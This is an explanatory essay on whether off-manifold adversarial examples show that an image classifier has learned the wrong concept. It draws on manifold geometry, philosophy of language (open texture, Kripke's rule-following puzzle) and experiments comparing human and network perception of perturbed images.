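# Off-manifold and on-manifold adversarial examples as tests of what a classifier has learned

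## What do on-manifold and off-manifold mean?

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. The example is on-manifold if the altered picture is still of a kind that a camera or a pen could have produced, and off-manifold if it carries a faint pattern of noise that no natural picture contains. A classifier that mislabels a slightly unusual handwritten 8 seems to have learned incorrectly what counts as an 8, but it is much less clear that it has learned anything incorrectly if it mislabels an 8 with engineered noise added.

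### Images as points

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Networks usually take photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. MNIST's greyscale images of handwritten digits have only 784 numbers, one per pixel.

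Such a list gives the coordinates of a point, just as two numbers give a place on a map. Input space is the set of all these points. For CIFAR-10, it is a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Almost all of these points look like television static when displayed as images, so a point picked at random almost certainly will too.

A classifier computes a probability for each class at every point in the cube, including images of static, and returns the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the surface where the returned class changes. It has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so it is a line on a flat map and a 3,071-dimensional surface in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space.

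### Ordinary adversarial examples

Adding a small change δ, the perturbation, to an image x that the classifier labels correctly gives a new image, x + δ. By the usual definition, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also adopts, x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier's top answer is no longer the correct class and the size of δ stays within a fixed limit. Deciding which class is correct requires a standard outside the classifier, and *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) points out that this is usually human judgement.

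Researchers measure the size of δ either by the largest change to any single coordinate or by its straight-line length. The common limit for CIFAR-10 is a change of 8/255 per coordinate, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an image file. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 coordinates by the full limit has a straight-line length of about 1.7. Two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart, so the search stays in a small neighbourhood of x. The limit is a rough stand-in for the condition that people see no change of class.

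The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, break each round of it into four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image: for every coordinate, how fast the classifier's loss (its measure of error) rises as that coordinate increases.
2. Rescale the gradient to a chosen step size.
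3. Add this step to the perturbation built up so far.
4. Cut the total back to the size limit, and keep every coordinate between 0 and 1.

The rounds repeat until the label flips or the budget runs out. Their unrestricted attacks on natural images allowed at most 50 rounds. None of the four steps requires the result to resemble a natural image. The perturbation can point in any direction in the 3,072-dimensional input space, and only the gradient determines that direction.

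### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up. The surface of the Earth, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, because two numbers, latitude and longitude, specify any place on it. The manifold hypothesis says that data such as images lie on unknown low-dimensional manifolds inside their high-dimensional space (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025, *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*). The dimension of the manifold is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary and still be an image of its kind.

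For example, one small dataset holds 698 greyscale photographs of a sculpted face, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) explains that the photographs differ only in camera position, which two numbers describe, and lighting, which one number describes. So the photographs, treated as points in a 4,096-dimensional space, should lie on a curved three-dimensional surface.

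Ordinary photographs come with no such list of dials, and whether the hypothesis holds for them is contested. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat two textbook reasons for believing it. The first is that every natural image has close neighbours, reached by small changes in contrast or brightness. The second is that random pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that natural images are rare, and they would also be rare if they filled a tiny region with all 3,072 dimensions.

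Measuring the distances between data points gives a better estimate of the dimension. If data fill a d-dimensional sheet, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power d, so d can be estimated from the distances between nearest neighbours. Pope and colleagues used this method to estimate that CIFAR-10 has 13 to 26 dimensions and ImageNet has 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted. They also tested the method on artificial dog pictures from an image generator with 128 input numbers. When they held all but ten of those numbers fixed, the estimates settled around ten.

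Ten dimensions is an easy case, though. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, made synthetic images with exactly 100 dimensions, and the nearest-neighbour method returned only 34 to 40. Their method, which estimates the dimension from a trained image generator, returned 98 and 100 on the two sets they made. Estimates for MNIST's handwritten digits also vary widely. The same method gave between 66 (for the digit 1) and 152 (for the digit 9), where nearest neighbours gave about 14. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, used a related technique and got an average near 130.

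The dimension of the image manifold remains uncertain even with the newest estimates. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, estimated it from both the distances and the angles between neighbours. Their variant for images of uneven contrast gave 32 to 34 for two CIFAR-10 classes and 39 to 59 for two ImageNet classes. Evening out the contrast of the koala photographs raised one of those estimates from 45 to 70. The dimension also differs from class to class, and *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) presents evidence that image collections form several disconnected manifolds and that an image's class label is a good guide to which one it belongs to.

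This uncertainty matters somewhat for MNIST, where a dimension of 152 out of 784 is almost a fifth of the space, so the manifold is less thin than it is usually pictured. It matters little for ImageNet. Even if the true dimension were ten times the highest of these estimates, more than 99 per cent of the dimensions of input space would still lead away from the manifold.

### Splitting a perturbation in two

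Every perturbation of a point on a manifold is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Suppose that images had only three coordinates and that all natural images lay in the plane where the third coordinate equals 0.5. If we add δ = (0.03, 0.04, 0.12) to a natural image, the part along the manifold is (0.03, 0.04, 0), with length 0.05, and the perpendicular part is (0, 0, 0.12), with length 0.12. By the Pythagorean theorem, δ has length 0.13. Adding only the first part would give another natural image, while adding the second moves the image out of the plane, where there are no training examples.

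A real manifold presumably curves, so a straight step along its tangent is only approximately on-manifold. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a tangent step of 0.1 ends about 0.005 outside the circle. This error is negligible for tiny steps, but a longer search has to follow the surface.

When a manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space, nearly every direction is nearly perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues show that a random perturbation spreads its squared length evenly over all n dimensions of input space, so a manifold of dimension k receives a share of k/n, and the whole perturbation is about √(n/k) times as long as its on-manifold part. With n = 3,072 and k = 26, the on-manifold share of the squared length is under 1 per cent, and the whole perturbation is about 11 times as long as that part. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) found in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness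 and Generalization* that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles, but the baseline for that finding is random noise, which does much the same.

Making this split on real images requires knowing which directions lie along the manifold. Nobody has an equation for the manifold, so researchers use trained networks instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original. A generative model produces new images that resemble its training data, often by turning a short list of random numbers into an image.

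Latent space is the space of these short lists. Shamir and colleagues used 16 latent coordinates for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10, in place of 784 and 3,072 pixel values. To find the directions along the manifold near a given image, they nudged each latent coordinate in turn, decoded the result and recorded how the image changed. These changes span a flat approximation to the manifold near that image, and projecting δ onto it gives the on-manifold part of δ.

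A change along the manifold makes a fair test only if it preserves the image's true class. Moving far enough along the manifold can turn a handwritten 5 into a genuine 6, and then "6" is the correct answer. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed image that the classifier gets wrong and whose original class is still the most probable one under the true distribution of images.

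### Three meanings of "manifold"

So far "the manifold" has sounded like one object. In the literature it is at least three, and authors slide between them.

In the strictest sense, the manifold is the exact support of the data, roughly the set of images that can occur, and anything outside it has probability zero. Stutz and colleagues use this sense in their argument about EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which certain background pixels always have the same value. Changing one of those pixels even slightly moves the image outside the support.

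More loosely, "on-manifold" means in the region of high density, where natural images are common. In this sense, being off-manifold is a matter of degree, and someone has to choose the threshold. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) acknowledges that real images lie near a manifold but seldom exactly on it. It states its theorems for the exact case, arguing that the data's thickness doesn't matter when the noise level is well above it. The manifold's apparent dimension also depends on the scale at which the data are viewed. For points on the surface of a thin ring-shaped tube, Kamkari and colleagues' method assigned two dimensions from close up and one from far away, where the tube looks like a circle.

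In the third meaning, the manifold is the set of all images that a trained generator or decoder can produce from points in its latent space. This is the only one of the three that anyone can compute with for photographs. However, it depends on the particular network and how it was trained. Its dimension cannot exceed the number of latent coordinates, which the network's designer chooses.

The same picture can be on-manifold under one of these meanings and off-manifold under another. An untouched test photograph of an aeroplane, for example, lies in the support by definition, and presumably in the region of high density. But it lies outside the autoencoder's output range, because the rebuilt image never matches the original exactly. Shamir and colleagues handle this gap for their own test images by using the flat approximation around the rebuilt image as if it ran through the original.

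After a faint adversarial perturbation is added, the photograph is still off the manifold under the third meaning. Under the second, the answer depends on the threshold. Under the first, it depends on the camera's noise. If the sensor adds a little independent noise to every pixel, the support has as many dimensions as the input space, and a perturbation no larger than the noise stays within the support. The first meaning would then exclude almost all of the examples that people call "off-manifold".

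An image can also be on a generator's manifold without being natural. Stutz and colleagues saw their generators produce some irregular letters that, strictly speaking, did not belong to the true set. Arguments about adversarial examples tend to rely on the first or second meaning, while experiments on photographs tend to rely on the third, so the experiments support those arguments only to the extent that the generator reproduces the data accurately.

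### What a classifier has learned

Here, a learned concept is the rule a trained classifier uses to assign inputs to a class. The concept includes both the set of inputs that get the label and the features that determine the label, such as a pen stroke, the outline of a wing, or a texture too faint for people to notice. Salvatore and colleagues define the set of inputs as all points in the input cube where a network gives the class a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class, a confusing name here because its members need not look natural.

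A classifier's performance on natural images does not determine how it classifies points off the manifold. In the three-coordinate world, every natural image has 0.5 as its third coordinate. Classifier A answers "cat" when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. Classifier B adds 10 × (third coordinate − 0.5) to the first coordinate, then applies the same threshold. The added term is zero for natural images, so A and B always agree on them, and no test set of natural images could tell the two apart. Off the plane, they disagree on some points because B uses the third coordinate, which A ignores.

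The difference between A and B matters when an image is perturbed. Both classifiers label the point (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) "not cat". To flip A's label, the first coordinate has to rise by a little over 0.1, a change along the manifold that yields another natural image. Raising the third coordinate by a little over 0.01 is enough to flip B's label. Shamir and colleagues expect that the decision boundaries of real networks also nearly coincide around natural images but can differ a good deal in parts of input space that contain no training or test images.

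## Why might an off-manifold perturbation fail to test a concept?

In the three-coordinate world, a tiny step out of the plane of natural images flips classifier B's answer, so it is tempting to conclude that B has learned the wrong rule. But nobody ever showed B an image outside the plane or told it what to answer there, so its answers there may not count against it. The case for excusing B rests on four premises:

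1. The way a concept applies to things that occur fixes the concept's content.
2. Images off the data manifold do not occur.
3. Training supplies labels only for images that do occur.
4. A classifier makes an error only where there is a right answer for it to miss.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a concept such as "cat" gives no right answer off the manifold. Adding premise 4 implies that no output there is an error, so an off-manifold perturbation cannot reveal a mistaken concept. Premise 3 instead supports a separate conclusion, that the classifier could not have learned the right answer even if one exists.

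### Three versions of the argument

The no-label version uses premises 1, 2 and 4. On this view, there is no fact about whether an off-manifold image shows a cat. If so, the classifier's outputs on such images are neither right nor wrong, so they cannot show that it has learned a mistaken concept.

The undetermined-label version relies on premise 3 instead. It grants that the image has a correct label but holds that the training data fit many rules that label the image differently. This supports the conclusion that the classifier made no error in learning from its data, and that more data of the same kind would not have helped. But its concept may still be wrong. Similarly, someone who has learned the word "swan" only from white birds may understandably adopt a rule that wrongly excludes black swans.

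In the irrelevance version, the classifier is wrong about the image, but the error doesn't matter because such images never occur in use. This is a reason to spend effort elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the classifier has learned the concept. It is also a good reason only as long as nobody chooses the inputs deliberately. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that reads handwritten digits by machine and pays the sender €5 whenever a letter goes to the wrong address. An attacker who finds images that the machine misreads can put them on envelopes to collect the money, and those images then occur in use, however rare they were before.

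### A classifier with one unconstrained weight

Suppose every input has two coordinates, x1 and x2, and all the data lie on the line x2 = 0. The class is positive if x1 is above zero and negative if it is below. A classifier computes the score x1 + 100·x2 and returns its sign. The second term is always zero on the data, so the classifier labels every data point correctly.

At the point (1, 0) the score is 1. Moving to (1, −0.011) changes it to 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, which flips the answer. Along the data line, flipping the answer from the same point takes a move of more than 1, about a hundred times as far. The decision boundary crosses the data line at an angle of only about 0.6 degrees, so it stays close to the data for a long way. Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016, according to Freiesleben, that real adversarial examples have this geometry: they lie slightly outside the data and close to a tilted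 boundary.

The weight of 100 is left over from before training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how fast the loss changes with that weight. If the score is w1·x1 + w2·x2, the rate for w2 contains the factor x2, which is zero for every training example. So w2 keeps its initial value, whatever that was, and more examples from the line would not change it. Many designers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. This would pull w2 towards zero, but because of the designer's preference for small weights rather than any evidence in the labels.

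Whether this classifier has the wrong concept depends on what x2 measures. Suppose first that x1 is the temperature of pure water in degrees Celsius, the classes are "above freezing point" and "below freezing point", and x2 is the reading of a second instrument that is connected to nothing. The right answer at (1, −0.011) is still "above", and the classifier gets it wrong because it relies on a meaningless reading.

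Now suppose that x2 is the mass of salt per unit mass of water, that the classes are "liquid" and "frozen", and that all the training samples were pure water. Seawater is about 3.5 per cent salt and freezes near −1.9 °C, so the correct rule is roughly the sign of x1 + 54·x2. A weight of 100 on x2 is too large, but a weight of zero is also wrong, because it would label seawater at −1 °C as frozen. The point (1, −0.011) would be water with a negative amount of salt, so it has no correct label.

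The training data and the classifier are the same in both cases. The undetermined-label version applies to the disconnected instrument and the salty water. The no-label version applies only to the negative salt, because water with negative salt could not exist, not because nobody had collected any.

The example also requires the data to lie exactly on the line. If x2 varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, the term 100·x2 would vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier would mislabel about 16 per cent of the points at x1 = 1. These errors would show up on an ordinary test set, and training would reduce the large weight that causes them. The premise that training leaves off-manifold behaviour open is therefore strongest in directions where the data vary least.

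### Open texture

The no-label version has a precedent in the philosophy of language. Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have "open texture". As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define it in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a predicate such as "is a cat" has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor any fact outside language determines whether it applies. Waismann's example is a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Speakers have never settled whether such a creature would be a cat.

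Waismann made the same point about gold. People define gold by contrast with certain other metals, which leaves "other directions in which the concept has not been defined". If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, the existing definition would not settle whether it was gold.

Open texture differs from vagueness. People can make a vague word like "tall" precise by agreeing on a cutoff, since they know where the doubtful cases are. They cannot do this for open texture, because they do not know in advance which cases will be doubtful. A handwritten digit halfway between a 5 and a 6 is a vague case, and people do write such digits. A picture off the manifold might be a case of open texture.

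However, open texture gives premise 1 less support than it seems to. Established use can settle cases that have never occurred. Probably no cat has ever sat on a glacier in a copper diving helmet, but a picture of one would plainly show a cat. Shapiro and Roberts observe that several of the standard examples are doubtful because an assumption behind the word has failed. "Mother", for instance, became unclear once the woman who produces the egg, the woman who carries the child and the woman who raises it could be three different people. Noise too faint to notice does not obviously violate any assumption behind "cat" or "8", although a screen full of static might.

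Many philosophers make an exception for words for natural kinds, such as "gold", because they expect later science to settle the unforeseen cases. This exception doesn't help much with handwritten digits, since there is probably nothing to discover about what makes a mark an 8 beyond how people write and read it.

Waismann also shifts between the no-label and undetermined-label versions in his own wording. In a passage that Zeifert reproduces in *Rethinking Hart*, he bases open texture on people's inability to foresee every condition in which they will use a term. But there could still be a right answer in a case they did not foresee. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticises him on this point for failing to separate claims about meaning from claims about knowledge.

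### Rules that past use does not fix

The undetermined-label version resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work in 1982. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains it with an arithmetic example. Suppose a speaker has never added a number as large as 57. She is confident that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every addition she has done fits both functions. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's explanation that he had given himself only finitely many examples of the function. The rules x1 and x1 + 100·x2 likewise agree on every example that anyone has labelled.

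The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that the speaker meant addition. One answer is her dispositions, the replies she would give if asked. This answer looks even better for a trained network than for a person, because a network has a definite output for every point in input space, while a person can respond to only finitely many sums in a lifetime.

But if dispositions define the rule, systematic error becomes impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who answers 10 to "6 + 5", 11 to "6 + 6" and 12 to "6 + 7". If her replies define what she means, she is following some other rule correctly rather than adding badly. Similarly, if we judge a classifier's outputs against a concept that those same outputs define, the classifier can never be wrong, even when it labels an ordinary photograph of a cat "truck". We can learn from its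 outputs which rule it follows, but we need a separate standard to judge whether that rule is the right one.

Kripke's puzzle does not excuse failures off the manifold any more than failures on it. Because a training set is finite, a quus-like rule could match every training image and still misclassify the next natural photograph. If lacking a label meant that an image had no right answer, the photographs in a test set would have no right answers either. Appealing to the concept behind the word "cat" does not avoid the puzzle, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it, concerns the contents of thoughts as well as the meanings of words.

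In the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, a community of speakers may say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. For images, the corresponding standard would be the labels that human viewers agree on, and their agreement could extend well beyond naturally occurring images.

### Artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that some of the patterns that fool neural networks may be artefacts, which are systematic, repeatable patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare in a photograph. Critics of neural networks have tended instead to treat the patterns as random noise, and defenders as real regularities that people cannot see.

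An artefact can carry information and still mislead. Buckner gives the example of the Gibbs phenomenon, which occurs when a signal with an abrupt jump is approximated by adding up smooth waves. The approximation overshoots beside the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never eliminates it. The overshoot is useful for locating the jump but not for estimating the signal's value there. Buckner therefore doubts that anyone can classify a pattern as an unwanted artefact without knowing how it arose and what it will be used for.

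Buckner connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which means green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so something other than the observations must favour "green". W. V. O. Quine suggested that evolution has shaped which similarities people find natural. A pattern that affects a network's classifications but not people's is unnatural in this sense. Buckner points out that it might still be worth tracking, since Quine expected mature science to stop relying on everyday similarity.

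Because x2 never varies in the data, it predicts nothing, so the large weight on it is neither an artefact of this kind nor a hidden regularity. A network's sensitivity to a faint texture may be different, since the texture might vary across natural photographs and help to predict the class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit features that predict the class in the data but that people do not use from those that exploit irregular blind spots of one trained model, which the paper calls adversarial bugs.

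The undetermined-label version of the argument applies only to bugs, where the training data didn't determine the label. When an attack exploits a predictive feature, the classifier learned from natural images to rely on that feature, even if the attacked image lies off the manifold. Buckner suggests training networks of many different designs on the same data as a partial test for telling artefacts from real patterns. A pattern that all of them learn is less likely to be an artefact of any one design.

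### The argument in machine learning

Versions of the argument go back to the first papers on adversarial examples in neural networks. According to Freiesleben, Szegedy and colleagues thought these examples lie in regions of low probability, where neither training sets nor test sets contain images. This would explain how a network can do well on a test set and still fail on inputs very close to its images. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues came closer to the no-label version by suggesting that adversarial examples often describe "impossible worlds", meaning unrealistic inputs. Browne and Swift replied that some attacks work on objects in the real world. Freiesleben also disagrees with Wachter, and holds that the dangerous examples close to the original images are often realistic images of a kind the classifier has not seen, while the meaningless ones lie further away.

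Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, use the term "off manifold hypothesis" for the idea that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because these come from outside the distribution of the training data. They remark that the idea has attracted little attention. The hypothesis is about what causes the failures, and it is compatible with the failures being errors.

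Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, come close to the irrelevance version. They study image collections in which the most common class has up to a hundred times as many images as the rarest. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, works poorly for the rare classes. Xian and colleagues partly blame perturbations that move far from the class's manifold, which in their view "do not meaningfully contribute to robustness on the semantic support", the region where real members of the class lie. Their method penalises the search for adversarial examples when it moves away from the manifold. They measure this distance in feature space, using the numbers the network computes just before its final layer, rather than in pixels.

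They also offer a proof that this training controls the classifier's expected loss under unrestricted attack. The proof splits that loss into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, and bounds the second by ρ times the largest possible loss, where ρ is tiny because natural data rarely lie far from the manifold.

This step does not follow, because an attack starts from a natural image and moves it, so the rarity of off-manifold images in nature does not limit how often an attacker can reach them. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the data are spread evenly between x1 = −1 and x1 = 1. A change of 0.011 in x2 can flip the label of every point, but by the same reasoning the off-manifold loss would be zero, since no data point lies off the line.

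The experiments support the method better than they support the claim behind it. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, adding only the manifold penalty raised accuracy under attack from 25.9 to 27.6 per cent overall, and from 12.1 to 15.8 per cent for the rare classes. The attacks in this test could leave the manifold, so the penalty helped against ordinary attacks, but the result is not evidence that off-manifold attacks are unimportant.

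Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, measures vulnerability in a way that avoids the faulty step. Huang defines the escape energy of each point on the manifold as the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that carries it to the decision boundary. The path to the boundary may leave the manifold. A classifier's vulnerability at a given budget is the share of natural data whose escape energy is within that budget. For the evenly spread data and a budget of 0.011, this share is 100 per cent if paths may leave the line and 1.1 per cent if they must stay on it. Which figure matters in practice depends on what an attacker can do to the inputs, which cannot be determined from the shape of the data.

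### Is an off-manifold error an error?

An output is an error only if some other output would have been correct, and the definition of an adversarial example also presupposes a correct class. Freiesleben notes that some inputs have no correct class, because experts disagree about them or because they are unrealistic. If no off-manifold image has a correct label, then the ordinary adversarial examples found there are not misclassified, and by this definition they are not adversarial examples. A defender of the no-label version therefore has to deny that classifiers make errors off the manifold. Defenders of the other two versions can accept that these are errors and excuse or discount them.

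Researchers seldom conclude that off-manifold images have no correct label. Kindermans and Staats treat the true class boundary of their drawn curves as undefined in pixel space, yet they call the errors they find there inexcusable mistakes, which makes sense only if the altered pictures have correct labels.

A defender of off-manifold tests could argue that the classifier seems defective because it gives different answers to two pictures that look the same, whatever the right answer is. A kitchen scale that gives two readings for the same bag of flour is faulty even if nobody knows what the flour weighs.

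But this description implies that the altered picture has a correct label after all. The original has one, and if the altered picture ought to get the same answer, that label is correct for it too. To avoid this, the defender must deny that the two pictures ought to get the same answer, even though people cannot tell them apart. That denial is plausible only if people's concepts stop applying at the edge of the manifold. Whether they do is partly an empirical question about whether viewers still name the class readily and agree with one another when they look at such pictures.

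## Do human concepts apply to images off the manifold?

Whether a human concept applies to an image off the manifold seems to depend on how far the image is from natural ones. A photograph of a panda with faint noise added is off the manifold, but people still call it a panda without hesitation, which suggests that it has a correct label. A screen of random static is much farther from natural images, and people are at a loss to label it.

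### Close to natural images

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after noise is added. It is weaker evidence about human concepts than it looks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the noise is smaller than one step on the 256-level brightness scale, so an ordinary image file cannot store it. Zhou and Firestone (2019) add in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that human eyesight may lose patterns this faint before classification begins. If so, a viewer who answers "panda" is in effect looking at the original photograph, and the answer is not evidence about images off the manifold.

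The limits of human eyesight don't explain every difference between people and networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that networks are also fooled by changes of colour or pose that anyone can see. Still, a fair test of human concepts needs noise that people can see.

People do see larger perturbations. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), viewers noticed more than 80 per cent of the time that an image had been altered at 8/255, the common limit for CIFAR-10. They can still name the object, however. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people made relatively few errors classifying single adversarial images, even with changes of up to 16/255.

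Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, estimate that people's answers are stable under random perturbations with a straight-line length of up to 30. For a photograph of the usual ImageNet size, that typically changes each coordinate by about 20 brightness steps. Random noise is almost entirely off-manifold, so people give steady, shared answers in at least one region off the manifold. If shared human judgement is the standard, images in that region have correct labels.

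Elsayed and colleagues are more cautious, observing that a perturbed photograph probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene. They find it philosophically difficult to say what the real class of such an image is, so they assume that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. The evidence from visible noise supports this assumption for most perturbations, but not all.

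### Can the noise sway people too?

Human judgement would be an unreliable standard if adversarial noise misled people as it misleads networks. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people, who saw each picture for about a sixteenth of a second and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They designed the perturbations, which were 32 brightness steps in size, to fool ten networks at once, and put an extra layer in front of each network to imitate the blurring in the human eye.

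In the cat and dog task, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on clean ones. Noise might lower accuracy just by degrading the picture, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down. For 22 of the 35, accuracy was lower with the adversarial version than with the flipped one. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the targeted class more often than chance, which degraded picture quality alone would not explain.

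The effect is small. Veerabadran and colleagues report that adversarial noise raised error rates by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down noise, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. (Their 38 participants split across the three tasks exactly as Elsayed's did, so this is presumably the same data and not a replication.) They also gave 50 other people unlimited time to classify the cats and dogs. The error rate was 13.5 per cent with adversarial noise and 8.9 per cent with the control noise, so noise this strong may hide some useful detail, but most answers were still correct.

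Someone who glimpses a spider and reports a snake has made a mistake, which a longer look usually corrects. Hurried judgements can therefore be wrong, but the label is still determinate, because the longer look is the standard for judging the glimpse.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much weaker noise, between 2 and 16 brightness steps. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants compared two altered versions of one picture and said which looked more like a given class, such as which of two versions of an omelette looked more like a cat. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed the two versions towards different classes and asked about each class in turn. People's choices shifted with the question, so they were not just picking the cleaner or the noisier picture.

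On average, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of only 2 steps, they did so 52 per cent of the time in the experiment with two target classes, whereas a network that had played no part in making the noise did so 85.3 per cent of the time. People and networks apparently share some sensitivity to these patterns. But the noise only affected people's judgements of which picture looked more like, say, a cat, and they could have this small bias while fully agreeing that both pictures show omelettes.

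### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv and colleagues found perturbations that change the class people report. They showed pictures to 119 people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations computed from an ordinary network had almost no effect, but those computed from a robust network, meaning one that has undergone adversarial training, had a large effect. When these perturbations had a length of 30, people no longer named the original animal in about 90 per cent of reports. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people reported it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. A length of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130.

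The effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. It also began at perturbation lengths that researchers usually treat as harmless. People began to choose the target animal more than 10 per cent of the time at a length of about 9, while a limit of 8/255 per coordinate allows a length of up to 12 in an image of this size.

Whether people, too, have adversarial examples depends on whether the altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. If people look at it properly and see a bird, then "bird" is the correct answer by the standard of human judgement, and a network that gives it is right. Keeping the label "dog" would require some other standard, such as the picture's history. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that an alteration of limited size can change an image's class than that human vision has made an error.

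The result is also less direct evidence about images off the manifold than it might seem. Gaziv and colleagues did not measure how far their pictures were from natural ones, and a change that turns a dog into a convincing bird may run partly along the manifold. They also started some searches from pure noise, which is certainly off the manifold, and people reported the intended animal 70 per cent of the time. But those people had to pick one of nine animals, and the researchers concede that the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some animals.

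### Do robust networks draw the same boundaries as people?

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes Gaziv's result as a sign that robust networks come close to seeing the same animals as people do. Other comparisons are mixed. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), researchers altered images as much as possible while keeping a network's response the same, and people recognised the altered images better when the network was robust. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that adversarial training made networks no more similar to the macaque visual cortex.

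In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one robust network confidently called one thing and another confidently called something else, such as a lion and a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures with four networks. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The networks' answers matched people's 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority view of the other nine viewers predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

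The two networks gave opposite answers on every picture, so exactly one of them agreed with each viewer, and the average over the four networks had to be about 50 per cent. The experiment could have shown that one network agreed with people much more often than the others did, but it did not. A better measure of the general gap between networks and people comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual viewers 67.3 per cent of the time, while viewers agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

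Many of these pictures do not look natural. The generator had learned to draw one class at a time, and the search gave it blends of two. The pictures are on the manifold only in the sense that a generator can produce them, and many are probably far from the region where natural images are common. People still largely agreed about which of the two labels fitted better. When viewers said they were certain, their answers matched the majority of the other viewers about 93 per cent of the time, while the four networks still predicted those answers only at chance. So people can judge unnatural pictures consistently even when networks do not share their judgements.

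### Far from natural images

Other researchers have made "fooling images", which a network labels with great confidence although people see only an abstract pattern or coloured static. Zhou and Firestone asked whether people could guess the network's label for such images. They ran eight experiments on 1,800 people in all, mostly using these images and altered photographs and digits. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74 per cent of the time. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can decipher the images.

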